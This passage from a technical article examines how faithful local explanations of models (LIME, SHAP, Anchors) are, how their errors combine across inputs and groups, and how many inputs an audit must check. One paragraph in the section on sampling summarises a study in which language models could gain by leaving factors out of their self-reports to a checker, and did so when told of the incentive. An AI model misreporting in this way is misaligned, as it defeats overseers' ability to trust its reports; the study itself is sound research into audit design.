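times the surrogate's squared error over the whole neighbourhood. The reason is short. On all inputs with the same weighted sum as x, the surrogate's output is exactly f(x), so any difference between f(z) and f(x) there is also an error of the surrogate. These inputs include every z that agrees with x on the k features, and a random z does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ. The errors on these inputs can't exceed the total error divided by their probability.

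With k = 5 and σ = 3, each feature flips about 5% of the time and the factor is 1.28, so good fidelity implies that the inference is nearly as good. With σ = 0, the samples cover the whole space evenly and the factor is 32. The error could then be low across the samples but much larger on the inputs the reader cares about.

### Making the region part of the explanation

The definition that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use, a region R together with a simple classifier g, makes it possible to measure two things separately. The local loss is the probability that g and f disagree on a fresh input that falls in R:

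L = Pr[g(X) ≠ f(X), given that X is in R].

The local mass is the probability that a fresh input falls in R at all:

Λ = Pr[X is in R].

Here X comes from the data the model receives in use, so artificial inputs don't count. Suppose an explanation is the rule "the model approves applicants with no debts and an income above 40,000". If 8% of applicants fit that description and the model rejects 3% of them, the local mass is 0.08 and the local loss is 0.03.

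Either number is easy to make good alone. If R contains only x, a constant equal to f(x) has no loss, but it adds nothing to the prediction the user already had. If R is the whole space, the mass is 1, but g has to imitate f everywhere. A g that managed this could replace f, and one that didn't would have a high loss. Useful explanations have a low loss on a region between these extremes that is large enough to matter.

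Sometimes a linear surrogate can't be accurate over a region that holds more than a tiny share of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, one with radius 1, one slightly smaller and one slightly larger. A random input is equally likely to fall on any of them. The model returns +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. For any point on the outer sphere, and any explanation of it that consists of a ball and a linear classifier, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

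The labels along a straight line outwards from the centre are +1, −1 and +1 in turn, but a linear classifier can change its answer only once along a line. A large ball also contains enough of each sphere for its curvature to matter. A low loss therefore requires a ball small enough to contain only a nearby patch of the spheres. The area of such a patch becomes tiny as the number of dimensions d grows, because halving the width of a small patch divides its area by about 2^(d−1).

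For d = 2, the limit on the mass is 1/3, which is a loose restriction. For d = 10, it is about 0.00005, or one input in 20,000. For d = 30, it is about one in 69 trillion, so nobody would expect to see a second input that the explanation covers. Anyone who wants to check explanations from the outside also needs more inputs as the local mass shrinks.

The theorem concerns one artificial dataset and limits only linear surrogates in balls, not explanations in general. Like the folding network, the model on the three spheres can be described exactly in one line: it returns −1 if the input is at distance 1 from the centre and +1 otherwise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of real image classifiers are also extremely local, because a map of the important pixels in one photo would hardly work for another. They argue this from examples and did not measure it.

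### Rules and trust regions

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) took up this problem two years after LIME, using the example of a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. When the model rates a sentence containing "not bad" as positive, LIME's explanation gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might expect "not" to have the same effect in a sentence containing "not good", but it doesn't, and nothing in LIME's explanation indicates this.

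An anchor is a rule that specifies the region where it holds. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the model almost always rates a review as positive if it contains both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule does not apply. In the terms of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the conditions, and the surrogate is a constant.

In its basic form, the search starts with a rule that has no conditions and so applies to every input. It tries adding each condition that is true of x, samples inputs that satisfy the extended rule, and keeps the condition for which the model's prediction stays the same most often. It repeats this until the samples give enough confidence that the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time, a threshold that users can change. Among the rules that pass, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer those that apply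 to the most inputs.

For a model that predicts whether loans will go bad, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a prediction of "bad". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the rule also had to include a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Inputs near the model's decision boundary may need longer rules, which usually apply to fewer inputs. At worst, the rule lists nearly every feature of x, and the region where it holds contains almost nothing but x.

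Users know where an anchor applies, and in a user study anchors helped people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. But an anchor lacks the slopes of a linear surrogate, so it doesn't show how close an applicant is to a different decision or which change would bring it about. The 95% holds for the inputs that the method samples, which may not resemble real ones. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the remaining features from real records. For images, they keep part of the original and lay another photo over the rest, which produces pictures such as a beagle's face underwater. A rule can apply to many such pictures and to almost no real photos except the one it explains.

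Another approach is to keep the existing explanation and then work out how far from x it holds. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around x in which the surrogate stays within a chosen error of the model. A cube of half-width w contains the inputs in which every feature is within w of its value in x. The method, which needs only the model's outputs, samples inputs from a cube and compares the surrogate with the model on each. If every sample passes, it tries a larger cube, and if one fails, a smaller one.

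The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. If a fraction p of the inputs in a cube fail clearly, then Q random samples miss all of them with probability at most exp(−pQ). With 1,000 samples and 1% of the inputs failing, this bound is about 0.00005. But if only one input in 10,000 fails, 1,000 samples will miss the failures about 90% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues offer more elaborate sampling schemes that concentrate on suspicious areas, which helps when there are many features, but sampling alone cannot rule out a small enough exception.

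In one test where the right answer was known, the model's output near x rose by 1 for each unit of increase in any feature, while the explanation had a slope of 0.75 for each feature. These small errors added up when all the features moved together. The largest cube around x that kept the total error under 0.25 had a half-width of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, each one could move by only 0.0001.

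On real data, LIME's regions were usually wider than SHAP's, though the allowed error was again a generous 0.25. SHAP's surrogate typically matched the model exactly at x but diverged from it at a shorter distance than LIME's did. For one credit applicant, LIME's surrogate was off by more than 0.25 at x, so it had no valid region, while SHAP's explanation of the same prediction did have one. On this credit data, LIME's explanations of other people inside a region shared an average of 85% of their top five features with the original explanation, modestly more than the 77% for people outside.

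These cubes measure how far the features can move, not local mass. A wide cube might contain few real applicants if most combinations of features inside it never occur, and a narrow one might contain many if applicants cluster around x. Anyone applying an explanation to other people would need to count how many of them fall inside the cube.

### What a faithful surrogate can miss

Even a surrogate that matches the network closely over all the real data can leave out the reason for having a network at all. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates this with the linearity score, which is the R² between a network's predictions and the linear surrogate that fits them best:

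λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)).

The formula is the same as for local R², but X now ranges over the whole dataset, so g is a global surrogate. For a network trained on the curve x·sin(x), the score was about zero, as expected, since no straight line fits that curve.

One network predicted medical insurance costs and had a linearity score of 0.92, meaning that a linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in its predictions. When Eshbaugh compared the models with people's actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. The network's advantage over a simple model was in the 8% of the variation that the surrogate left out.

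The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model for less obvious reasons. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of person, its best linear imitation would be the same as the best linear model of the costs. So part of the gap must come from the network's own errors, which the surrogate copied, or from how Eshbaugh fitted and tested the models. In either case, the coefficients of a faithful surrogate can be a poor guide to what drives insurance costs.

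Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in those areas, but 0.086 lower in the richest 10%, which the network had never seen. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reflect this change.

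## How errors combine across inputs

Suppose a bank has a local surrogate for each of last year's applicants, and every surrogate is slightly wrong. If someone uses them all to describe the model, whether the errors accumulate depends on what they claim. One bad surrogate can undermine a claim about every applicant, but a claim about average accuracy is as reliable with a million surrogates as with ten.

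### Joining the surrogates into one function

One way to use many surrogates together is to divide the inputs into regions and assign one surrogate to each region. To predict the model's output for an input, a user finds the region that contains it and runs the surrogate for that region. The surrogates then form a single function G. If region k contains a share wₖ of the inputs and the average squared error there is Dₖ, the average error of G with K regions is

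D(G, f) = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_K·D_K.

Each input falls in exactly one region, so its error counts once. The overall error is a weighted average of the regional errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however many regions there are.

The overall error in Burger's half-moons experiment was an average of this kind, taken over regions at different distances from each explained input.

Joining local surrogates greatly reduces the error for the product function f = x1·x2. Its surrogate at a point (a, b) is b·x1 + a·x2 − ab. If we divide the domain, where both features run from −1 to 1, into 100 squares with sides of 0.2 and use the surrogate for the centre of each square, the mean squared error is about 0.000011 in every square, and therefore also for the joined function G over the whole domain. The surrogate for (0.8, 0.5), used alone over the whole domain, has a mean squared error of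 0.57.

R² scores do not combine in this way. The surrogate's R² is 0.985 within 0.2 of (0.8, 0.5) and 0 within 0.2 of (0, 0), an average of about 0.49. But when the two surrogates are joined into one function over both patches, the R² is 0.996. The output averages 0.4 in one patch and 0 in the other, and the joined function captures this difference, which neither local score takes into account. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average the R² scores of individual inputs, so the low score of LIME's linear surrogates on the Digits dataset doesn't show how well they would imitate the network if they were joined.

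A low average error can also be guaranteed by how the surrogates are built. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which introduces a method for building global explanations from local ones, measures fidelity by predicting each input with the surrogate assigned to it and averaging the losses. If every input has its own SHAP surrogate, this average is zero, because SHAP matches the model exactly at each explained input, and the joined function is just a list of the model's outputs. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of random forests on four healthcare datasets. SHAP reproduced the forests' scores exactly, while LIME's fidelity was lower and varied more from case to case. SHAP's result follows from its definition, so it is not evidence that one patient's explanation holds for another.

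*ExplainReduce* has a second measure for this, instability, which is the average loss from applying each input's surrogate to that input's nearest neighbours. This measure is more relevant to anyone who wants one surrogate to cover many inputs.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose two explainers are applied to a model with yes-or-no outputs. The first produces surrogates with a local loss of 5% at every input, meaning that each surrogate disagrees with the model on 5% of the inputs in its region. The second produces surrogates with no loss at 90% of inputs and a loss of 50% at the other 10%. Both explainers have an average loss of 5%, but one in ten of the second explainer's surrogates predicts the model's outputs in its region no better than a coin toss.

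Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a measure that tells them apart. A user chooses a threshold γ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of inputs whose local loss reaches it:

L_γ = Pr[local loss at X ≥ γ].

With γ at 10%, the explainability loss is 0 for the first explainer and 10% for the second. With γ at 3%, it is 100% for the first and still 10% for the second. Which explainer is better therefore depends on how much error the user can tolerate. Someone who needs nearly perfect explanations would prefer the second, provided they can recognise the bad ones.

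The average does put a limit on the explainability loss. If a share L_γ of the inputs have a loss of at least γ, they contribute at least γ·L_γ to the average, so

L_γ ≤ (average loss) / γ.

If the average loss is 5%, at most 10% of inputs can have a loss of 50% or more, and the second explainer reaches this limit. A low average loss therefore means that severe failures can occur at only a minority of inputs.

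Some studies of real datasets report how fidelity varies between inputs. Laugel and colleagues coloured each test point in the half-moons data by LIME's local fidelity at that point. LIME did badly where the random forest's boundary ran in a different direction from its overall course. They also gave the standard deviation of the fidelity scores across each dataset, shown here in brackets after the mean, where 1 is a perfect score.

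| Dataset | LIME | Samples drawn around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.97 (0.03) |
| Cancer | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) |
| Credit | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| News | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.07) |
| Tennis | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.98 (0.02) |

The method with the better average also had the smaller spread on every dataset. Its standard deviation on the credit data was still 0.12, so some applicants got much better explanations than others.

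Shrestha and colleagues found a similar pattern with HF-LIME. For a neural network trained on credit data, the standard deviation of the error across inputs was 0.125 for LIME, 0.034 for LEMON and 0.031 for HF-LIME, averaged over six kernel widths. As with the average error, much of the improvement seems to come from the sampling that LEMON and HF-LIME share. HF-LIME also had the lowest median error and the narrowest interquartile range in the two datasets whose error distributions they plotted at LIME's default width.

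A surrogate that predicts a model's output poorly can still identify a feature that matters to the model. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* used LIME to explain 100 predictions of a model that detects attacks on connected healthcare systems. The surrogates had an R² of 0.332 ± 0.175, and their predictions differed from the model's probability by 0.351 on average. Yet replacing the feature that LIME ranked first lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.382, compared with 0.091 for a random feature.

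### Comparing groups

Bad explanations matter more if they are concentrated in one group of people. If a group makes up a share q of the inputs, its average error can be as high as the overall average divided by q. For example, if the surrogates disagree with the network on 5% of all applicants, the rate could be 50% in a group that makes up 10% of applicants, and 100% in a group that makes up 5%.

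Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured such differences on four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's agreement with the network was 21.4 percentage points lower for one racial group than on average, even though overall agreement was above 85% for every model they explained. For networks that predicted reoffending or deaths in intensive care, however, the largest shortfall was under one percentage point.

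The group with the worse explanations was not always the minority. On an income dataset, LIME's agreement with a neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the worse group was 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the worse group's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the people. Since 6.9 is about a third of 20.6, the other group made up about a third of the people and the worse group about two thirds. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in healthcare, where LIME and SHAP explanations had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients. One explanation it cites is that minority groups are often underrepresented in training data.

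Balagopalan and colleagues found no gaps for SHAP when its explanations used all the features, which is expected because those explanations match the model exactly at each input. Gaps appeared when they limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make an explanation easier to read. They also retrained LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the samples that a first fit had misclassified. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained in some cases.

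A surrogate's accuracy can also vary across groups other than protected ones. The linearity score of Eshbaugh's California house-price network was only 0.289 in the poorest 10% of areas, less than half its value elsewhere. A linear surrogate that summarizes the network reasonably well in most areas could therefore be inaccurate in the poorest ones.

A bank may want to use the surrogates to find out whether its model approves two groups at different rates. In this case, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Let E be the prediction from the surrogates and B the model's own prediction, and write E = B + e, where the error e is positive if the surrogates approve someone the model rejects. Taking averages within each group and subtracting gives

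gap in E = gap in B + (average e in group 1 − average e in group 2).

Balagopalan and colleagues prove this. Suppose the model approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. If the surrogates' approval rates are two percentage points too high in both groups, the gap is still ten points. If they are five points too low in group 1 and five too high in group 2, both rates are 55% and the gap disappears. This can happen even when the surrogates agree with the model on 95% of applicants in each group. Much less accurate surrogates can get the gap right if their errors cancel within each group.

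### Claims about every input

Some claims allow no exceptions. Suppose a regulator concludes that a model never uses postcode because 100 separate explanations show no effect of postcode. If each explanation has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 1,000 explanations, the chance that at least one is wrong is above 99.99%, even though the average failure rate is 1%. A wrong explanation doesn't show that the model uses postcode, since the model might ignore postcode at that input too. But the regulator's argument relied on every explanation being right, and at least one is probably wrong.

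Failures are often not independent. In Laugel and colleagues' map of the half-moons data, LIME's bad explanations cluster where the boundary changes direction. If the 100 inputs form ten independent clusters, and the ten explanations in each succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one failure drops to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If all 100 succeed or fail together, it is 1%.

The union bound holds however the failures are related. It states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

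Pr[at least one failure] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If each of 100 explanations has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chances sum to 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. At least one failure can in fact be certain. If there is always exactly one wrong explanation, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be it, then each has a 1% chance of being wrong. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of any failure, the failure rates would have to average 0.05% or less. For a million inputs, they would have to average one in 20 million or less, which would take an enormous number of checks to establish.

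Claims about every input are easier to support when the largest possible error in each region is known. If every surrogate stays within 0.01 of the model throughout its region, the joined function stays within 0.01 of the model everywhere. If the joined function then gives everyone with savings a default probability below 0.30, the model must give them a probability below 0.31. An average error of 0.01 would not guarantee this for any particular person.

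A feature can affect a model's output even when every local surrogate is exactly right and gives that feature a coefficient of zero. For example, a model might return 0.2 for every applicant in the north of a city and 0.6 for every applicant in the south, whatever their finances. A surrogate fitted entirely within the north is the constant 0.2, and one fitted entirely within the south is the constant 0.6. Each is exactly right in its own region and gives location a coefficient of zero, but location completely determines the model's output. The joined function depends on location because it uses location to choose between the surrogates.

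To rule this out, the division into regions must not depend on location either. If neither the division nor any surrogate depends on location, and every surrogate stays within 0.01 of the model's output, then moving an applicant to another part of the city can change that output by at most 0.02. The effect of location may still not be exactly zero.

Errors can also add up when explanations overlap. Suppose we collect 20 rules of the form "the model approves everyone who meets these conditions" and predict approval whenever at least one rule applies. If each rule wrongly covers a different 1% of rejected applicants, the collection wrongly covers 20% of them. The joined function avoids this because it uses only one surrogate for each case.

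Even when errors do not accumulate in this way, an explanation of one person's prediction can be wrong when applied to other people. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested this by using explanations of positive predictions to classify other cases. LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of 3.33% on a loan dataset, 15.71% on German credit data and 19.78% on the FICO credit dataset. The other methods compared had no false positives on any of the three datasets.

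### Adding up slopes along a path

A local slope describes the effect of a small change. A user might estimate the effect of a large change, such as doubling someone's income, by making many small changes in turn and adding up their effects. If these changes form a path of length 2 and each slope could be wrong by up to 0.1, the total could be wrong by up to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Dividing the path into 20 steps of length 0.1 gives the same limit, because each step can add an error of up to 0.01, and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

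If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, many of them cancel. Their variances add, so with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, the standard deviation of the total is

0.01 × √20 ≈ 0.045.

The product function shows why independence can be too optimistic. Let both features equal t, so that f = t², and move t from −1 to 1 in 20 steps of 0.1. The slope along this path is 2t. Over one step, the output really changes by

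(t + 0.1)² − t² = 0.2t + 0.01,

but someone who uses the slope at the start of the step would predict 0.2t. Every step therefore underestimates the change by 0.01, and the total error is 0.2. The true output is 1 at both ends of the path, but adding up the slopes gives 0.8 at the far end. Each slope is exactly right at the input where it was calculated. The errors add up because the function bends upwards all along the path.

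With 40 steps of half the length, the error falls to 0.1. Using the slope at the middle of each step instead would remove the error for this function. If a function bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, some of the errors would cancel, but nobody can count on this without knowing something about its shape.

The total is easy to check by running the model at both ends of the path. The same check works for Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes in this way. The check can't confirm that the method divides the total correctly between features, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. Someone who only wants to predict the output at the far end can instead use a surrogate fitted there, since its constant term removes the need to add anything up. Errors can grow faster than in this example when the result of one approximation is the input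 to the next, as happens between the layers of a network.

### How many surrogates are enough

Joining surrogates keeps the average error low, but it may take a great many of them. In the product example, the error of the surrogate for (a, b) is

x1·x2 − (b·x1 + a·x2 − ab) = (x1 − a)(x2 − b).

In a square that extends 0.1 from its centre in each direction, the error is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The domain is 2 units wide and each square is 0.2 units wide, so 100 squares cover it. Halving the width of the squares reduces the largest error to a quarter, 0.0025, but takes 400 squares.

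The number of surrogates needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. If a function curves in ten dimensions and needs cubes of the same width, there are ten positions along each dimension, which makes 10¹⁰ cubes. Nobody could read ten billion surrogates, even if every one were simple and accurate.

This calculation divides the space more finely than necessary. The surrogate for (0, 0) has an error of x1·x2, which is small along both axes as well as in the square around the centre. The region where the error stays within 0.01 is shaped like a cross and covers 5.6% of the domain, compared with 1% for the square. No other point's surrogate covers more, so at least 18 surrogates are needed, and 100 are sufficient.

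A more important objection is that the number of surrogates needed depends on where the function curves and where the data lie. If a function multiplies two of its features and adds a weighted sum of eight others, it has ten dimensions but curves in only two of them. A linear surrogate reproduces the weighted sum exactly, so 100 surrogates are still enough. The data can reduce the number further. If x1 and x2 are always equal, all the inputs lie on the diagonal of the domain, and only ten of the 100 squares contain any. If ten features were always equal to each other, ten cubes would also be enough. In such cases, adding a million applicants would not increase the number of surrogates needed.

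The objection is right that neither the number of inputs nor the number of features fixes the count, but the count can still be very large. The folding network in the earlier example has just one feature and more than a billion straight pieces. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's three spheres pose a similar problem in many dimensions. By their theorem, a linear surrogate for a point on the outer sphere can cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data if its local loss is to stay below 1/6. The outer sphere holds a third of the data, so covering it takes at least

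(1/3) / 3^(1−d) = 3^(d−2)

explanations. That is 6,561 in ten dimensions and about 23 trillion in 30.

The number of surrogates needed also depends on which features they may use. Describing the model on the spheres takes trillions of linear surrogates in the original 30 features, but three constant surrogates, one for each sphere, describe it exactly if an input's distance from the centre is a feature.

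## How many inputs must be checked

Nobody explains every input that a model will receive. A bank might explain a few hundred of last year's decisions and find that the surrogates match the model well. What this shows about the model's other decisions depends on how the bank chose those few hundred, and even more on what it takes to check whether a single explanation is right.

### No failures in 300 inputs

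Suppose a share p of all explanations are bad, by some definition that the bank fixed in advance. If it picks n inputs at random, the chance that all of them have good explanations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If the failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. After such a run, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

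Showing with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε generally takes about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) inputs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, use this as the baseline for testing whether a model uses a particular feature. Without needing any explanations, the tester picks random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and looks for a pair with different outputs.

The number of inputs that must be checked doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. A sample of 300 works as well for a network with a billion linear pieces as for a linear model. But the result only puts an upper limit on the share of inputs with bad explanations. Among a million applicants, nearly 10,000 could still have bad explanations, and the sample doesn't identify them. Claims that allow no exceptions need far larger samples. One such claim, about a million inputs, required a failure rate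 below one in 20 million, which would take about 60 million successes in a row to establish.

The sample also has to be random. If the company being audited can predict which cases an auditor will check, it can handle those carefully and neglect the rest. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar problem with language models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. If the checker uses the report to decide what to verify, a model can gain by leaving a factor out. Choosing a small share of the checks independently of the report removes this incentive without increasing the total amount of checking. Results from five language models on four benchmarks were consistent with this, though the models responded reliably to the incentive only when they were told about it explicitly.

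The hardest condition for the bank to meet is being able to tell whether each of the 300 explanations is good. A SHAP explanation always matches the network's output at the input it explains, so the bank also has to check it on other inputs.

### Explanations that recur

The simplest source of other inputs is the sample itself, if the same explanation applies to several inputs in it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that names the type of landscape in a photo. The classifier labels one photo "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". If containing a zebra is enough to justify the label, other photos with zebras should get the same label.

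They distinguish two versions of this requirement. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another input gets the same prediction if the explanation is true of it, even if the explainer gave it a different explanation. Suppose 20 photos contain a zebra. The explainer gives "contains a zebra" as the explanation for 12, and the classifier labels all 12 "savannah". The explainer gives other explanations for the remaining eight, and the classifier labels six of those "savannah" and two "tundra", because of snow. The consistency of the zebra explanation is 12 out of 12, or 100%, but its sufficiency is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

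For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision, the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same prediction as the original input, so it equals one minus the local loss. SHAP has perfect consistency. Its values and the average output add up to f(x), so two inputs with identical SHAP values must have the same output. Dasgupta and colleagues don't assess SHAP's sufficiency, because SHAP doesn't specify a region.

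To estimate either score from a sample, they find, for each input, the other sampled inputs that share its explanation (or that the explanation is true of) and count how many get the same prediction as that input. An input with no matches scores zero. They tried this on four ways of explaining a linear model that rates movie reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Explanation | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
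|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word of the review | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the estimate is zero even though both true scores are 1. The true scores are 1 because an explanation that repeats the whole review is perfectly consistent and sufficient. The estimate is zero because no two reviews are the same, so no two share an explanation.

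The number of inputs required therefore depends on how many different explanations there are. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with decision trees trained on census data. They used the path to each leaf as the explanation, so the true scores were again 1. A tree with 64 leaves needed very few records, but with 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9. This is roughly what we would expect if all the leaves were equally common. A given record would then have about a 12% chance, or e^(−2.1), of sharing its leaf with none of the other 4,299 records, which would give an estimate of 0.88.

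Their theorem guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε with

(12/ε)·ln(3/ε)

inputs for each distinct explanation. For ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, that is about 6,800 inputs per explanation, or 14 million for the large tree. The experiment shows that far fewer can be enough. In both cases, however, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of explanations.

SHAP values have many digits and almost never repeat. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of raw SHAP values was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data and 0.93 on a bank's marketing data, but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Rounding also changes what the test measures, because two inputs with the same rounded values can have different outputs.

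If explanations never repeat, no estimator can reliably measure their consistency or sufficiency from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample (with probability 1) even though one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other scores only 0.5 on both. The scores also depend on who is in the sample. When they split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four methods in one population and SHAP in the other. A bank that checks its explanations on last year's applicants would have to check them again if the mix of applicants changed.

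### Testing an input with its neighbours' explanations

Even if no two applicants have exactly the same surrogate, a surrogate made for one should work for others nearby. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, build a measure on this. The usual way to test fidelity is to explain a real input and try the surrogate on artificial points around it. Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), does the reverse. It starts from a real input X, picks a random point X′ near it, and uses the surrogate for X′ to predict the model's output at X:

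MNF = E[(f(X) − g_X′(X))²].

Despite its name, MNF is an error, so lower is better. It counts errors only at X, which is always an input that really occurs, even though the point X′ may be artificial.

Li and colleagues show why this matters with the function f = x1 − β·x1·x2². In all the real data x2 is zero, so f equals x1. But a linear surrogate fitted to standard Gaussian noise around the origin gives x1 a slope of 1 − β. If β = 3, the slope is −2, so the output appears to fall as x1 rises, although it rises for every real input. A surrogate fitted to minimise MNF gives x1 the correct slope of 1.

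However, if a third feature x3 always equals x1 in the data, then x1, x3 and 2·x3 − x1 are equally good surrogates by this measure, even though f ignores x3. The surrogate for an unusual input may also mostly describe more common inputs nearby, which could be dangerous when the unusual input is a case of a rare disease.

Fitting surrogates to real inputs also creates a sampling problem. LIME can generate any number of altered copies of an input, but methods such as MAPLE, which learn from real data, reweight one limited set of inputs for each explanation. Their surrogates may match the model on those inputs and fail on new ones. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) asked a similar question, whether a model that is easy to explain around its training inputs is also easy to explain around new ones. They bounded the difference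 between the two cases using how much the model's output varies within a neighbourhood.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the sample + C·ρ·R·ln m,

leaving out a smaller term that depends on the confidence level. Here m is the number of sampled inputs and C is a constant that depends on the range of the outputs. R is the Rademacher complexity of the surrogates, which measures how well they can fit random noise. For linear surrogates, it is typically about 1/√m.

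The remaining factor, ρ, is the disjointedness factor. It measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m)·Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′,

where pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the i-th sampled input. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If none of them overlap, it is √m, and the bound no longer improves as the sample grows.

If each neighbourhood is uniform and contains a share s of the data, ρ is 1/√s. Multiplying by R gives 1/√(s·m), where s·m is the number of sampled inputs expected in one neighbourhood. The result depends only on that number, so even a million inputs are of little use if each neighbourhood contains only one of them.

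Another theorem in the same paper bounds the network's own mean squared error on new data. This error is at most four times the error on the training data, plus twice the MNF on new inputs, plus four times the MNF on the training inputs, plus a term proportional to ρ·R·ln m. The reasoning is that if simple surrogates can imitate a network over wide, overlapping neighbourhoods, the network can't be much more complicated than they are, which limits how much noise it can have memorised. A network that is easy to explain locally therefore has a better guarantee of accuracy on new data.

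Both theorems give weak numerical guarantees. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1, each neighbourhood contains 1% of the data, and there are 10,000 sampled inputs. With R = 1/√m and the constant from the proof, the last term in the bound on explanations is about 7, but no squared error can be more than 4. Even with a million inputs, the term is above 1. The theorems are more useful for showing how the width of the neighbourhoods matters. Surrogates fit the sampled inputs well in narrow neighbourhoods, but ρ is large. Widening the neighbourhoods reduces ρ, but a simple surrogate may then not fit.

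Li and colleagues tested whether any width avoids both problems, using neural networks trained on several small regression datasets from the public UCI archive. At suitable widths, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2, well below the worst case of m^0.5, without a sharp rise in MNF. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the last term at that rate takes about ten times as many inputs, compared with four times if ρ stayed constant. They then fitted explanations to half of the test data and tried them on the other half. As the neighbourhoods became wider, the error on the first half always rose, but the error on the second half fell over some ranges of width. The gap between the halves also narrowed in most cases, so the close match between very local explanations and the inputs they came from was partly due to overfitting.

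Li and colleagues point out that their result covers only the average over inputs, so it guarantees nothing about a particular applicant's explanation. For images and other data with many dimensions, the usual neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial. The bound on explanations also assumes that the network wasn't trained on the sampled inputs. Existing methods don't minimise MNF directly, so the bound applies to them only indirectly.

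### Auditing explanations from the outside

A company that screens job applicants controls both its model and the explanations it gives out, and might prefer explanations that make it look fair. Applicants could try to detect this by pooling what they were told. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor who has n random inputs, along with the model's output and the explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier. The auditor can't run the model on any other inputs.

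The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss, the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. (The paper's formula for local loss compares the surrogate's output at x′ with f(x), but f(x) is a slip for f(x′).) The estimate may be off by ε₂, and explanations whose local loss is within a fraction ε₁ of γ may be counted as either above or below it. The difficulty of the estimate depends mostly on the locality λ, the smallest local mass of any explanation.

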